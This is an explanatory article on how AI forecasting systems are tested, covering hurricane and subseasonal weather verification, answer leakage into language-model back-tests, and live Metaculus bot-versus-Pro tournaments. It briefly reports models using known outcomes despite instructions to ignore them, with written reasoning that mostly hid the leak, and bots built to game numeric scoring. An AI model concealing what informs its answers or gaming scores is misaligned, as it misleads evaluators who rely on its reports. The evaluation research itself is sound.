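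*Chronos-2* (2026) compares a pretrained model with a hub ensemble on relative WIS, following the protocol of RespiCast, the European hub. Using only past rates of illness, the model was competitive with the ensemble at short horizons and beat it at longer ones, especially for acute respiratory infection. Following a hub's scoring protocol does not by itself make a test live, but the ECDC now lists Chronos-2, used without any training on the hub's data, among RespiCast's contributing models. Its dated submissions can therefore show whether the advantage lasts.

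### Hurricanes

The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) has long tested its own forecasts much as a hub does. Every six hours during a storm, its forecasters predict the storm's position and maximum wind speed at set times up to 120 hours ahead. After the season, the NHC compares these forecasts, and those of computer models, with its final reconstruction of each storm's path and strength. The track error is the distance between the predicted and actual positions.

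CLIPER5, the baseline for track forecasts, uses only the storm's recent movement and the behavior of past storms. In the Atlantic in 2025, the NHC's average track error grew from 20 nautical miles (37 km) at 12 hours to 162 nautical miles (300 km) at 120 hours. Its skill score against CLIPER5 rose from 52% at 12 hours to 72% at 48 hours because the baseline's error grew faster than the NHC's.

Google DeepMind's model entered this test in 2025. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) found in the NHC's official *Forecast Verification Report* that the model was slightly more accurate than the official Atlantic track forecasts from 12 to 72 hours ahead. In the eastern Pacific, where the NHC set several accuracy records, DeepMind's model did especially well from 48 to 120 hours ahead. The comparison included only cases that all the models had forecast, so it left out the first two Atlantic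 storms, which came before DeepMind's forecasts were available. If a model's latest run finishes too late for forecasters to use, the NHC scores an adjusted version of the previous run.

The NHC evaluated its own forecasts alongside a competitor's, but its report is more credible because it found that the competitor did better. The margin in the Atlantic was small, however, and the season had only 13 storms. The NHC issued 240 forecasts for those storms, but successive forecasts of one storm tend to share the same errors, so they are not 240 independent tests.

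The lead was larger in 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports figures from James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to September 6. DeepMind's track errors were as much as 30% smaller than the official forecast's at five days. The two were about equally accurate on wind speed, where the best forecasts came from HCCA, a combination of models that corrects each one for its past errors. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that the Atlantic had no hurricane until October, so most of this evidence presumably comes from the Pacific.

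That first Atlantic hurricane, Isaias, became a popular example of DeepMind's accuracy. Its model pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start, while conventional models at first pointed to southeastern Louisiana, and the storm came ashore near Destin, Florida. One storm chosen after the event is weak evidence, and the results for Hurricane Lowell, which passed Hawaii in September, were more mixed. DeepMind's model had the smallest average track error for Lowell, but its predictions jumped back and forth. Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. Forecasters at the NHC deliberately change their predictions gradually, even though this loses some accuracy, because officials can't order and cancel an evacuation every six hours. Average track error doesn't measure the benefit of this steadiness.

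These results show that NHC forecasters' changes did not, on average, make track forecasts more accurate than the DeepMind model's own output. They don't compare AI with people working without it, because the NHC began using AI models in its operations in 2025 and its official forecasts could draw on DeepMind's.

Google DeepMind (2026) makes a different comparison in its own announcement, which says that its three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The claimed one-day lead is over those models, not over the NHC.

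A model's accurate forecasts of a hurricane's track can also hide poor forecasts of its strength. An AI model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) beat the NHC's track forecasts in 2025, but Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that it had essentially no skill at predicting wind speed. In August 2026, ECMWF introduced a correction that cut the wind speed error to a third in back-tests on 2025 storms. Forecasts of later storms are needed to test whether the correction works as well live.

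### Weather three and four weeks ahead

Forecasting more than two weeks ahead is so difficult that the average of past years is a strong baseline. In 2025, ECMWF launched the AI Weather Quest, a live competition in which teams submit worldwide forecasts every week for days 19–25 and 26–32. The targets are average temperature, air pressure and total precipitation. The competition divides past values for each place into five equally likely categories, from lowest to highest. Teams give a probability for each category, and the baseline gives each one 20%.

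The ranked probability score adds up the Brier scores for four questions: whether the outcome will be in the lowest category, the lowest two, the lowest three or the lowest four. The competition reports a skill score, RPSS, which is 1 minus the ratio of the forecast's score to the baseline's. A perfect forecast gets 1, the baseline gets 0, and a forecast worse than the baseline gets a negative score.

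Suppose a team gives the five categories probabilities of 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%, from coldest to warmest. If the week falls in the warmest category, the team scores 0.765 and the baseline scores 1.2, which gives the team a skill of 0.36. If it falls in the coldest, the team scores 1.765 and its skill is −0.47. A team that leans modestly towards warmth therefore has to be right more often than wrong to show any skill over a season.

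A team led by Microsoft researchers won the first season, September to November 2025. *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues, 2026) describes the team's entry, MicroDuet. It came first for all three variables at both horizons, beating 34 teams, physics-based models from six national and international forecasting centers, and a combination of those six models. MicroDuet also came first at both horizons in the winter season, so the result doesn't depend on a single autumn.

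The margins over the baseline were small. MicroDuet's skill score for precipitation was 0.06–0.07, meaning its forecasts were 6–7% better than assuming every category was equally likely. This was still two to three times the skill of the combined physics models, and each of the six centers' own models did worse than the baseline. A company with such results could truthfully advertise "three times the skill of the leading weather agencies" even though its model was only very slightly better than historical averages.

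MicroDuet also relies on physics-based forecasting rather than replacing it. It uses past errors to correct both ECMWF's physics-based forecasts and a version of them that another AI model has already adjusted. As with Google's disease forecasts, the organizers were connected to the winner, since two of Guan's co-authors work at ECMWF.

The competition's archive also lets other researchers compare models more fairly. ECMWF's AI model for these horizons took part from August 2025 to February 2026. *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) compared it with FuXi-S2S, a Chinese AI model, using the forecasts that the China Meteorological Administration had submitted live. Rerunning FuXi-S2S afterwards could have made its forecasts worse through a poor setup, or given it data that its operators did not have at the time.

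## How the answer leaks into back-tests of language models

Later corrections to the case counts leaked into the back-test of Google's disease-forecasting programs. A leak can help a language model that forecasts world events far more, because its training data or search results may contain the outcome itself. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways this can happen. Each needs its own remedy, so a tester who prevents one may still miss the others.

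### Outcomes in the training data

Developers usually state a model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data is supposed to end. If a test asks about events before that date, the model may have read what happened. In *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, Sarkar and Vafa (2024) gave a model transcripts of companies' earnings calls from September to November 2019 and asked it to predict each company's risks for 2020. The term "COVID-19", which did not exist at the time of the calls, appeared in 6.8% of the answers. They also asked a model to pick the winners of US House elections from the candidates' biographies. In races with a margin of 0.5% to 2%, which should be close to coin flips, it was right 70–80% of the time.

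Testers therefore prefer events after the model's stated cutoff, but its training data may include later events. Developers publish the cutoff to tell users when answers may be out of date, and it may not account for data they added later in training. For example, a version of GPT-4o had a stated cutoff of October 2023. When Paleka and colleagues asked it when President Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, it replied that it had no record of a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, November 15. This may have been a guess, since the press was already discussing a November visit in October. A model's release date is a much safer limit, because developers rarely change a model after releasing it under a given version name.

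### Pages that change after the forecast date

Many forecasting systems search the web, which makes back-tests harder. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, points out that a system researching Zohran Mamdani to predict New York's mayoral election will immediately find reports that he won. Testers usually try to prevent this with a search engine's date filter.

In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested how well these date filters work on Google and DuckDuckGo. For each of 393 resolved Metaculus questions, they set the filter to the day the question opened and fetched about 100 pages from each search engine. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, rated every page from 0 (no relevant later information) to 4 (reveals the answer). They counted a rating of 3 or more as major leakage, meaning the page at least allowed a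 strong inference about the answer.

| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with information from after the cutoff | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with major leakage on at least one page | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page that revealed the answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

Some publishers had updated old pages. One question, opened in November 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The filter let through a 2017 missile database whose publisher had since added launches up to 2023. It also let through a 2016 article with a "related articles" box that mentioned a launch in December 2023. Checking the date on the page doesn't always help. One page gave 2020 as its last update but mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. An omission can also reveal the answer. A CNN timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to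 2025 without listing a war, which answered a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

The percentages are approximate because the model's ratings exactly matched the human ratings on only 76% of 134 pages. A system that reads ten pages per question would also find fewer leaks than an audit that fetched about 100.

El Lahib and colleagues then measured how much the leaks helped. They gave gpt-oss-120b different groups of the pages from Google and had it forecast 93 yes-or-no questions that opened in 2025, after the model's knowledge cutoff.

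| Pages given to the model | Average number of pages | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.244 |
| No information from after the cutoff | 73.5 | 0.242 |
| Major leakage, including pages that revealed the answer | 4.8 | 0.108 |
| Only pages that revealed the answer | 2.6 | 0.129 |

The model scored barely better with the clean pages than with no pages, and both scores were close to 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. With the leaky pages, its score improved to 0.108 (0.10 in the paper's abstract). A tester who saw only that score would have credited the model with a skill it did not show with the clean pages.

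The experiment probably overstates the effect on a typical back-test. El Lahib and colleagues chose only questions for which at least one page revealed the answer, and they gave the model the leaky pages without the much larger number of clean ones. The problem is also smaller for recent questions, because publishers have had less time to update their pages. On Google, 46% of pages contained later information for questions opened in 2021, compared with 27% for those opened in 2025.

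### Search rankings

A search engine can leak information about later events even if every page it returns is old and unedited, because its ranking uses newer data. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results limited to before 2020. Pages about US politics ranked high, including one on how the Electoral College works, although the date had no strong link to politics until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 gave a prominent place to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the pandemic. Such results give a model a hint about which facts will matter.

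This evidence consists of selected examples, so it doesn't show how much rankings improve forecasts. Testers could avoid the problem with simple keyword matching or an older search model, but the system would then find worse information than in real use.

### Questions that reveal their own answers

The choice of questions can also reveal the outcome. Suppose a tester in 2025 uses a resolved question about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could have resolved by 2025 only if the answer was no. A model that has the test date can infer the answer without any information about her death.

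A set of questions that had all resolved by January 2024 included one about whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. The answer had to be yes, because a no could not be confirmed until 2036. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in that set had this flaw, as did at least 10% in another set. Testers can avoid it by using only questions for which they could have confirmed every possible answer by the test date.

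Questions written from news reports have a related problem, because reporters mostly cover things that happened. One set asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a street in Detroit in early November 2024. Someone who didn't know about the event would be unlikely to ask this. To test how much the wording of such questions reveals the answer, Paleka and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, on earlier questions from the same set. Its training data could not have included the events, and it had no access to news. It still picked the right answer out of four up to 80% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. On yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, which people had written before the events, it was right only 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

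### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

New models would be easy to test on old events if they could follow an instruction to forecast as if they did not know the outcome. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 questions from Metaculus and told them to use only knowledge available before January 1, 2023. Of these questions, 201 had resolved before the earliest of the models' knowledge cutoffs, so every model could have read the answers. The other 276 had resolved after the latest cutoff. If the instruction had worked, the models should have scored about the same on both groups.

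Without the instruction, the models did much better on the older questions. The instruction closed only 48% of that gap, ranging from 33% for politics and geopolitics to 91% for business. Li and colleagues suggest that knowledge of heavily reported events is harder to suppress.

Difficulty alone does not explain why the models scored better on the older questions. In the first two weeks of each question, Metaculus users had a Brier score of 0.232 on the older group and 0.243 on the newer one, a difference of 0.011. With the instruction in place, the difference was still 0.064 for ordinary models and 0.086 for reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering.

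On questions from the last three months of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, where lower is better. DeepSeek's training cutoff was around the end of that year, while GPT-5.1's was in September. On questions that came after both cutoffs, GPT-5.1 did slightly better, scoring 0.21 to DeepSeek's 0.23. DeepSeek's lead on the earlier questions therefore probably came from answers in its training data.

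Reading a model's written reasoning does not reliably catch the leak. An automated check found no information from after the imposed date in more than 98% of the reasoning on the older questions, yet the gap in scores remained. The leak was visible in some cases, such as when Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether any country would join NATO in 2023. It answered 100% and cited ratifications by Turkey and Hungary that came after the date in its instructions.

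Removing names from the input doesn't solve the problem either. Sarkar and Vafa deleted company names from extracts of earnings calls, and a language model still identified 70% of the companies.

### The 539 system

The Center for AI Safety's *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* (2024) presented FiveThirtyNine, or 539, which used GPT-4o and a basic web search to estimate probabilities. In a back-test on 177 events, it was correct 87.7% of the time, compared with 87.0% for the combined forecast of Metaculus users. That difference is about one event and is smaller than the stated margin of error of 1.4 points. The Brier scores were also close, at 0.0934 for 539 and 0.0952 for the Metaculus crowd.

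The system had this lead only after a recalibration that the crowd's forecasts did not get. Before it, 539 scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd. The method, called Platt scaling, can make cautious forecasts more extreme. In its simplest form, it replaces a probability p with a new probability p′ so that

ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) = a × ln(p / (1 − p)).

If a is 1.73, a forecast of 70% becomes 81%, 30% becomes 19%, and 50% stays the same. A company can legitimately build this step into its product if it sets the value of a using other questions. But crowd forecasts may also be too cautious, so a claim to forecast better than people should include a comparison in which both sides get the same treatment. FutureSearch made this point in a 2024 critique of four claims of human-level or superhuman forecasting, and disclosed its commercial interest in the question.

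The result also failed an independent check. Danny Halawi, who had led an earlier study of forecasting with language models, ran the published code on 324 other questions, all opened after November 2023. The system scored 0.195 and the crowd 0.141. The test was informal, and the questions seem to have been harder, since the crowd also did worse on them. But the system trailed the crowd by 0.054, 30 times its original lead.

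Leakage may explain part of the original result. According to a passage of the technical report quoted in the online discussion *AI forecasting bots incoming*, the team relied on the search engine's own date cutoff. Halawi also found that GPT-4o could name Mike Johnson as the new speaker of the US House, although he took over only in late October 2023, and that one of the Metaculus questions was about this. As far as the published criticisms show, nobody has rerun the original 177 questions with clean pages, so the size of the leak is unknown.

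### The AIA Forecaster

Bridgewater AIA Labs, part of an investment firm, made a more careful claim. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which ten copies of a language model research a question separately and each give a probability. Another copy looks for disagreements among the ten and runs further searches to resolve them. The system then applies Platt scaling.

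The main back-test used ForecastBench, a benchmark that includes forecasts from superforecasters, who were selected for top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. Other tests used prediction markets, where traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as a probability.

| Test | Questions | AIA Forecaster | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back-test, original ForecastBench set | 498 | 0.1076 | Superforecasters, 0.1110 |
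| Back-test, updated ForecastBench set | 602 | 0.1099 | Superforecasters, 0.1152 |
| Back-test, heavily traded markets | 1,610 | 0.1258 | Market price, 0.1106 |
| Live, August 2025 | 64 | 0.1002 | Market price, 0.1111 |

On the original ForecastBench set, the system's lead was not statistically significant. If the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap this large would occur by chance about 15% of the time. Alur and colleagues therefore claim only that the two are statistically indistinguishable. They also avoided the weakness of the 539 comparison by recalibrating the superforecasters' forecasts too. The system stayed ahead even when they chose the value of *a* that most favored the superforecasters.

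They also tried to measure leakage by having a language model flag search results that contained later information. In a sample of 502 results checked by hand, the model caught 16 of the 25 leaks but also flagged 65 clean results. Removing everything it flagged raised the Brier score only from 0.1159 to 0.1161. In a harsher test, they assumed a forecast of 50% for every question with at least five flags, which raised the score to 0.1166. Both increases are smaller than the system's lead of 0.0034 over the superforecasters.

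These checks are reassuring, but they cover only the leaks the detector could find. Alur and colleagues estimate that 1.65% of all search results leaked. But the nine missed leaks were among 421 results the detector had passed as clean, which is already 2.1%. The estimate looks too low, unless the two figures count different things.

The live trial avoided leakage entirely by using markets that were still open. The team ran the system on them every night from August 15 to 21, 2025, and scored the 64 that had closed by August 26. The system did slightly better than the market price, but Alur and colleagues acknowledge that 64 markets are too few to show a real difference. The trial also covered only events settled within 11 days and included no superforecasters.

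The claim that the system matches superforecasters therefore rests on the back-tests. The live trial shows only that it was competitive with market prices over a few days. Other systems have since reached a similar level on ForecastBench's live leaderboard, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026).

### Frozen archives and replayed markets

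The most direct remedy for edited pages is to search copies saved before the outcome. FutureSearch does this in its benchmark, Bench to the Future, which uses Google to rank results but shows the forecaster only pages saved before the question resolved. This keeps out later edits, but Google's current rankings can still reflect later events.

*Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) uses an archive of 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments from January 2024 to January 2026 instead of live search. It replays resolved questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, each with its own cutoff at least a day before the market closed. The database checks the exact time of every post and comment and returns only those written before the cutoff, so the model can't get around the restriction by changing its query.

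The researchers tested nine fairly small open models on 216 markets, with and without access to the archive. Access improved the Brier scores of eight models. The best, Qwen3-32B, went from 0.234 to 0.179. Searching helped most with sports and awards, where Reddit users discuss concrete facts in advance. It made forecasts worse on entertainment, where most questions asked whether a song would top the Billboard chart. The answer was nearly always no, but the models found posts by enthusiastic fans and raised their probabilities. These results suggest that search can help without leaks, which El Lahib and colleagues' experiment with clean pages did not show.

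The answer still leaks into Hindcast through its choice of questions. To find markets that Reddit had covered, Ye and colleagues had a language model rate how strongly the posts supported the outcome that occurred, and kept only markets with strong evidence. This favours questions on which Reddit pointed to the right answer, so it probably exaggerates the benefit of searching. They also selected almost equal numbers of yes and no outcomes, although 83% of the markets in the original pool had resolved as no. This penalises forecasters who sensibly assume that most such events don't happen. The archive also leaves out posts with a voting score below five, and users may have cast some of the votes after the cutoff.

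Hindcast's main results compare each model with and without Reddit, which doesn't show whether any of them could beat the market price. A frozen archive also doesn't prevent a model from having seen the answer in its training data. Hindcast avoids that problem by using models trained before the events, so testing a newer model requires newer questions.

### Models trained only on old text

Another approach is to train a model only on text from before a certain date. FutureSearch describes a proposal by the AI researcher Owain Evans to stop the training data in 2019 and ask the model about events such as the COVID-19 pandemic. Testers could then test the model on years of known outcomes instead of a few months' worth. Ye and colleagues mention two examples: DatedGPT, which has separate versions for different years, and Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model that reproduces the knowledge of 1930.

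Training a model only on texts from before a cutoff date doesn't rule out leakage. If developers choose old news about companies that still exist today, the selection favours companies that survived. Sarkar and Vafa therefore require developers to choose the texts without using later information. They also noted in 2024 that models trained this way were much smaller than the leading ones. A back-test of a small model with a 2019 cutoff can show whether a forecasting method works, but not how accurate an AI company's current product is.

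Leak detectors are easier to add to an existing system, but they can distort a test in another way. Suppose an article from March wrongly predicted that a bill would fail, and its publisher added a note in June that the bill had passed. A detector that removes the article also removes the wrong prediction, which would have misled a forecaster in March. Paleka and colleagues warn that this can make a system look better than it is. A copy saved in March would keep the wrong prediction without revealing the outcome.

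### What a back-test can support

Back-tests are essential for development because teams cannot wait several weeks for each score. Google's ERA, for example, needed scores for hundreds of programs in each search. Alur and colleagues used back-tests to compare ways of searching and combining forecasts. On ForecastBench, averaging ten forecasts improved the score from 0.1182 to 0.1140. Letting the model run its own searches improved the score from 0.1230, with no search, to the same 0.1140. The gain from averaging is unlikely to be due to leakage, since the single forecasts had access to the same kind of search results. The gain from searching could come from leaked answers that the searches found. However, the live trial supported a gain from searching, with the system scoring 0.3609 on the 64 closed markets without search and 0.1002 with it.

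Lightning Rod's post about its own forecasting model, *Foresight 32B beats frontier LLMs on live Polymarket predictions*, defends using back-tests to compare language models with each other. It argues that every model gets the same prompt and news, so any leak is available to all of them. The company accepts that even a subtle leak can distort a comparison with market prices, so it ran a live test.

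This defence is only partly right, because some models make better use of a leak than others. When Alur and colleagues compared models on their heavily traded markets, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.1076 and appeared to beat both the other models and the market price. They then found that 17% of its news searches had returned later information, affecting 57% of the benchmark. Each model ran its own searches in that test, so giving them all the same pages would have reduced the problem, but the models would still have differed in what they had learned in training.

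Poor results in a back-test are often more informative than good ones. Leaks usually help the system, so if it still loses to a market price or a crowd, it would probably lose in a live test too. This makes the AIA Forecaster's loss to the market price on heavily traded markets fairly convincing. However, a weighted average of its forecasts and the market price scored 0.106, better than either alone.

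For a good back-test result to count as evidence of accuracy, the events should come after the model's release, the documents should be copies saved before the forecast date, and the questions should have been written before the outcome. Few questions meet these conditions for a new model, and they cover only short horizons. A company that announces a model in June and publishes a back-test in August can show at most how well the model forecasts two months ahead. The company could have run a live test over the same two months.

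## Live tournaments between AI systems and expert forecasters

Metaculus has run live contests between AI systems and professional forecasters since 2024, in a series now called FutureEval. The AI entrants, called bots, research questions and submit forecasts on their own. As a team, the bots trailed the professionals in every season up to mid-2025, usually by a clear margin. In 2026 the two sides were nearly level.

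### How FutureEval works

Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, describes the spring season of 2026, when 173 bots competed on 327 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. A new question opened every two hours, day and night, and closed after 90 minutes. Few builders could have edited hundreds of forecasts by hand on this schedule, though it doesn't prove that the bots worked alone. Builders could change their bots between questions.

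Ten "Pro Forecasters", whom Metaculus selects for their accuracy and clear reasoning, answered 100 of the same questions. Metaculus chose these at random from each week's list, apart from some scheduling limits. The Pros had three days for each question, and the bots answered in the last 90 minutes of that period, so both sides could use news up to the same moment. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts so that the bots could not copy them. The Pros could see one another's forecasts and discuss them.

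Metaculus later annulled 30 questions, but only one was among the 100 shared questions, leaving 99 for the comparison with the Pros.

Metaculus combined each side's forecasts to compare the two sides as teams. It used the median for yes-or-no questions, rescaled medians for multiple-choice questions, and an average of the probability distributions for numeric questions. The bot team consisted of the ten bots that did best on the questions the Pros did not answer. Picking the ten best on the questions both sides answered would have favoured bots that were lucky on those questions.

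### Peer and head-to-head scores

For a yes-or-no question, the bot team's head-to-head score is

100 × ln(b / p),

where b is the probability the bot team gave to what happened and p is the probability the Pro team gave to it. A positive score favours the bots. If the Pros gave the outcome 70%, a score of −20 means that the bots gave it about 57%, and a score of −1.25 means that they gave it about 69%. The formula is 100 times the difference between the teams' logarithmic scores. Neither team can affect the other's half of it, so the score is proper.

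A forecaster's peer score on a question is the average of their head-to-head scores against everyone else.

| Forecaster | Probability given | Head-to-head scores | Peer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | +28.8 against B, +69.3 against C | +49.0 |
| B | 60% | −28.8 against A, +40.5 against C | +5.9 |
| C | 40% | −69.3 against A, −40.5 against B | −54.9 |

Peer scores on a question add up to zero, so a forecaster's score depends on who else entered. A peer score of 15 against strong rivals is a better result than 15 against weak ones.

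Metaculus ranks individual entrants by the sum of their peer scores, because a bot that answers only a few questions can get a high average by luck. A skipped question adds nothing to the sum, so skipping hurts a good bot but helps a bad one, which would probably have scored below zero.

### From a clear gap to a near tie

| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
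| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −7 to 6 |

The summer result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). If the two teams were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the summer one would occur by chance about 94% of the time. The interval in the table was calculated from that figure. It is wider than the spring interval, so the smaller summer gap is not stronger evidence that the teams are equally good. The spring result, based on 99 questions, still allows for a lead of almost 5 points for the Pros or about 2 for the bots.

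The bots' score got worse between late 2024 and mid-2025, although language models were improving. Metaculus suggests that this was partly because it added numeric and multiple-choice questions in 2025, which the bots found harder, and partly because the Pros had learned to work as a team. The bots probably did improve. Metaculus kept entering a bot that used GPT-4o, and over the four seasons that bot fell from 4th of 55 to 82nd of 96 as newer models overtook it. The evidence is imperfect because Metaculus changed the bot's prompt and news source during that period.

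A change in question types doesn't explain the jump in 2026. The share of multiple-choice questions, the bots' worst type, fell from 18% of the shared questions in Q2 2025 to 9% in spring 2026. But if the bots had scored the same on each type as they did in Q2, they would still have scored about −19 on the spring mix. The series has no comparison with Pros for the second half of 2025, so it doesn't show whether the gap closed gradually.

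The Pros had the better score on 64% of the spring questions, but the averages were nearly equal because many of the bots' wins were larger. Winning more questions does not necessarily mean forecasting better. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening. A forecaster who gives it 95% will beat one who gives it 90% nine times out of ten, by 5 points each time, but will lose by 69 points the other time and score worse on average.

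The bots led by 3.5 points on numeric questions, but that lead rests on fewer than 30 questions. Some builders had also found a way to raise their numeric scores without forecasting better. When the answer had to be a whole number, their bots put all the probability on whole numbers, which is hard for people who draw their forecasts on a screen. Metaculus changed the format of such questions when it discovered this.

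Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that all of Metaculus' questions are short-term. The company sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has an interest in humans staying ahead, but the point is correct. The spring questions resolved by the end of May, and a tie over a few months is weak evidence about five-year forecasts. Good Judgment also cites Metaculus as reporting that its Pros lead "by a large margin", which was true of the first four seasons but not of the two in 2026.

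### Why nine Pros beat every bot

Metaculus also ranked the Pros and bots individually on the 99 shared questions of spring 2026. Nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot, and two bots finished above the tenth Pro.

The teams were much closer than their individual members, mainly because combining forecasts helped the bots more than it helped the Pros. The ten Pros had an average peer score of 22.6. The six members of the bot team that made the overall top 20 averaged 18.0, and the other four had lower totals. The gap therefore shrank from at least 4 points between typical individuals to 1.25 points between the teams.

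Combining forecasts removes errors only if the forecasters make different ones. The Pros had read one another's forecasts and arguments, so each Pro's forecast probably included some of the group's judgement. The bots had worked separately. The top-ranked bot scored −4.51 on its own against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2.

Adding more bots eventually made the team worse. In summer 2026 the top ten bots scored −0.26 against the Pros, and all 274 bots together scored −12.08. Taking the median limits the effect of a few bad forecasts, but it doesn't help when most of the forecasts are weak.

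The individual ranking also depends on how many questions each bot answered. Preseen-Chestnut, from the forecasting company Preseen, had an average peer score of 23.2, higher than the averages of six of the ten Pros. It ranked 15th on total points because it answered only 71 of the 99 questions. The 95% interval for its average ran from 11 to 35, so the high score may have been luck. In summer, only four Pros finished above every bot.

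### What the model adds and what the software adds

A company that sells AI forecasts often builds its system around another company's language model. FutureEval can help separate the model's contribution from that of the system built around it, because Metaculus enters dozens of its own bots with the same short prompt. Most of these bots also use the same news search and combine five forecasts from their model, so they differ only in the model.

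These plain bots were hard to beat at first. One that used OpenAI's o1 won the tournament in Q1 2025, and one that used o3 came second of 96 in the next quarter. The choice of model then seemed to matter more than the software built around it. By fall 2025, 34 of the 39 builders who answered a survey were using a leading model, and the software started to make a visible difference. The best plain bot came 14th of 134 that season and 18th of 173 in spring 2026.

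In fall 2025, the top five bots built on GPT-5 beat Metaculus' plain GPT-5 bot by 5 to 11 peer-score points per question. Plain bots had been improving by about 0.9 points a month as new models came out, so Metaculus estimates that good software is equivalent to about nine months of model progress, though the range of leads corresponds to six to twelve months. The true value may be somewhat lower, because the five best bots of a season were probably also lucky. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, puts general models about six months behind specialised forecasting systems.

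The spring 2026 ranking is a less reliable measure of how much software helps. Nine of the ten highest-ranked builders surveyed that season used GPT-5.4, while the best plain bot used GPT-5.1. Builders could switch to a newer model during the season, but Metaculus kept its own bots unchanged, so some of the outside bots' lead probably came from newer models.

Narrower comparisons show how much individual parts contribute. The results in this table are not on a common scale.

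| What changed | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning effort | GPT-5.1 on its high setting and its standard setting | Peer score of 11.3 against 4.6 |
| Search service | DeepSeek-R1 with Perplexity and with AskNews | Peer score of 3.5 against 3.2 |
| Combining bots | Teams of 2–10 bots and the top bot alone, both against the Pros | About −2 against −4.5 |
| Recalibration | Bots' yes-or-no forecasts after and before Platt scaling | Brier score lower by 0.016 |

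In all eight pairs of bots that Metaculus tested in spring 2026, the bot that reasoned more did better. But a year earlier, o3 did worse on its high reasoning setting.

The evidence on search is harder to interpret. DeepSeek-R1 did better with AskNews than with no research, but the intervals for the two scores overlapped. Because both bots answered the same questions, comparing them question by question could reveal a difference even though the intervals overlap. Search made a large difference in the AIA Forecaster's live trial, perhaps because recent news can almost settle the answer when a market is days from closing.

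Surveys of bot builders provide weaker evidence than these direct comparisons. In spring 2026, Metaculus tested whether each of 33 bot features was linked to performance and found no statistically significant links after adjusting for the number of tests.

### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal contest open to people and bots, with about fifty questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people took the top two places in spring 2026 and Preseen's AI came third. At the time, Metaculus forecasters gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup. In September, AI systems took the top two places, the first time an AI had won the Cup. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) covered the result.

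Fifty questions can show that AI systems compete with very good human forecasters, but not which entrant is best. On the 99 shared questions in FutureEval, the 95% intervals for individual averages mostly extended 6 to 10 points either way. With half as many questions, they would extend about 9 to 14 points. The best and worst of the ten Pros were only 6.7 points apart, so even a clear ranking of them could easily change with another fifty questions.

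The Cup's rankings change a lot. Partway through the summer season, only two of the people in the spring top ten were still there. Two bots, manticAI and laertes, had also stayed, but Preseen-Chestnut had dropped to 40th. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, calls such results "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions". He works with Preseen, so he had a reason to give them more weight.

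A company can also make a Cup result sound better by choosing whom to count. In spring 2026, one of Metaculus' plain bots ranked 33rd of 1,130 entrants, in the top 3%. It also ranked 33rd among the 54 entrants who had forecast more than 75% of the questions, which is below the middle. The Cup rewards total points, so most of the people who ranked below the bot had answered few questions.

### Other live records

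FutureEval's Pros are experts in forecasting rather than in the subject of each question. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists that monitors American democracy, presents AI forecasts alongside those of subject experts in *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026). Its public register lists probabilities and written reasoning from the systems of three companies (Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch), along with forecasts from Metaculus users. It keeps annulled and resolved yes-or-no questions visible, so readers can still find bad forecasts.

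The register isn't yet a fair comparison, because the forecasts have different dates. Mantic's system made its forecasts on June 16, the experts could answer until July 27, and the Metaculus figures are from August 11. Metaculus users therefore had eight more weeks of news than Mantic's system, which could fully explain a worse score for Mantic.

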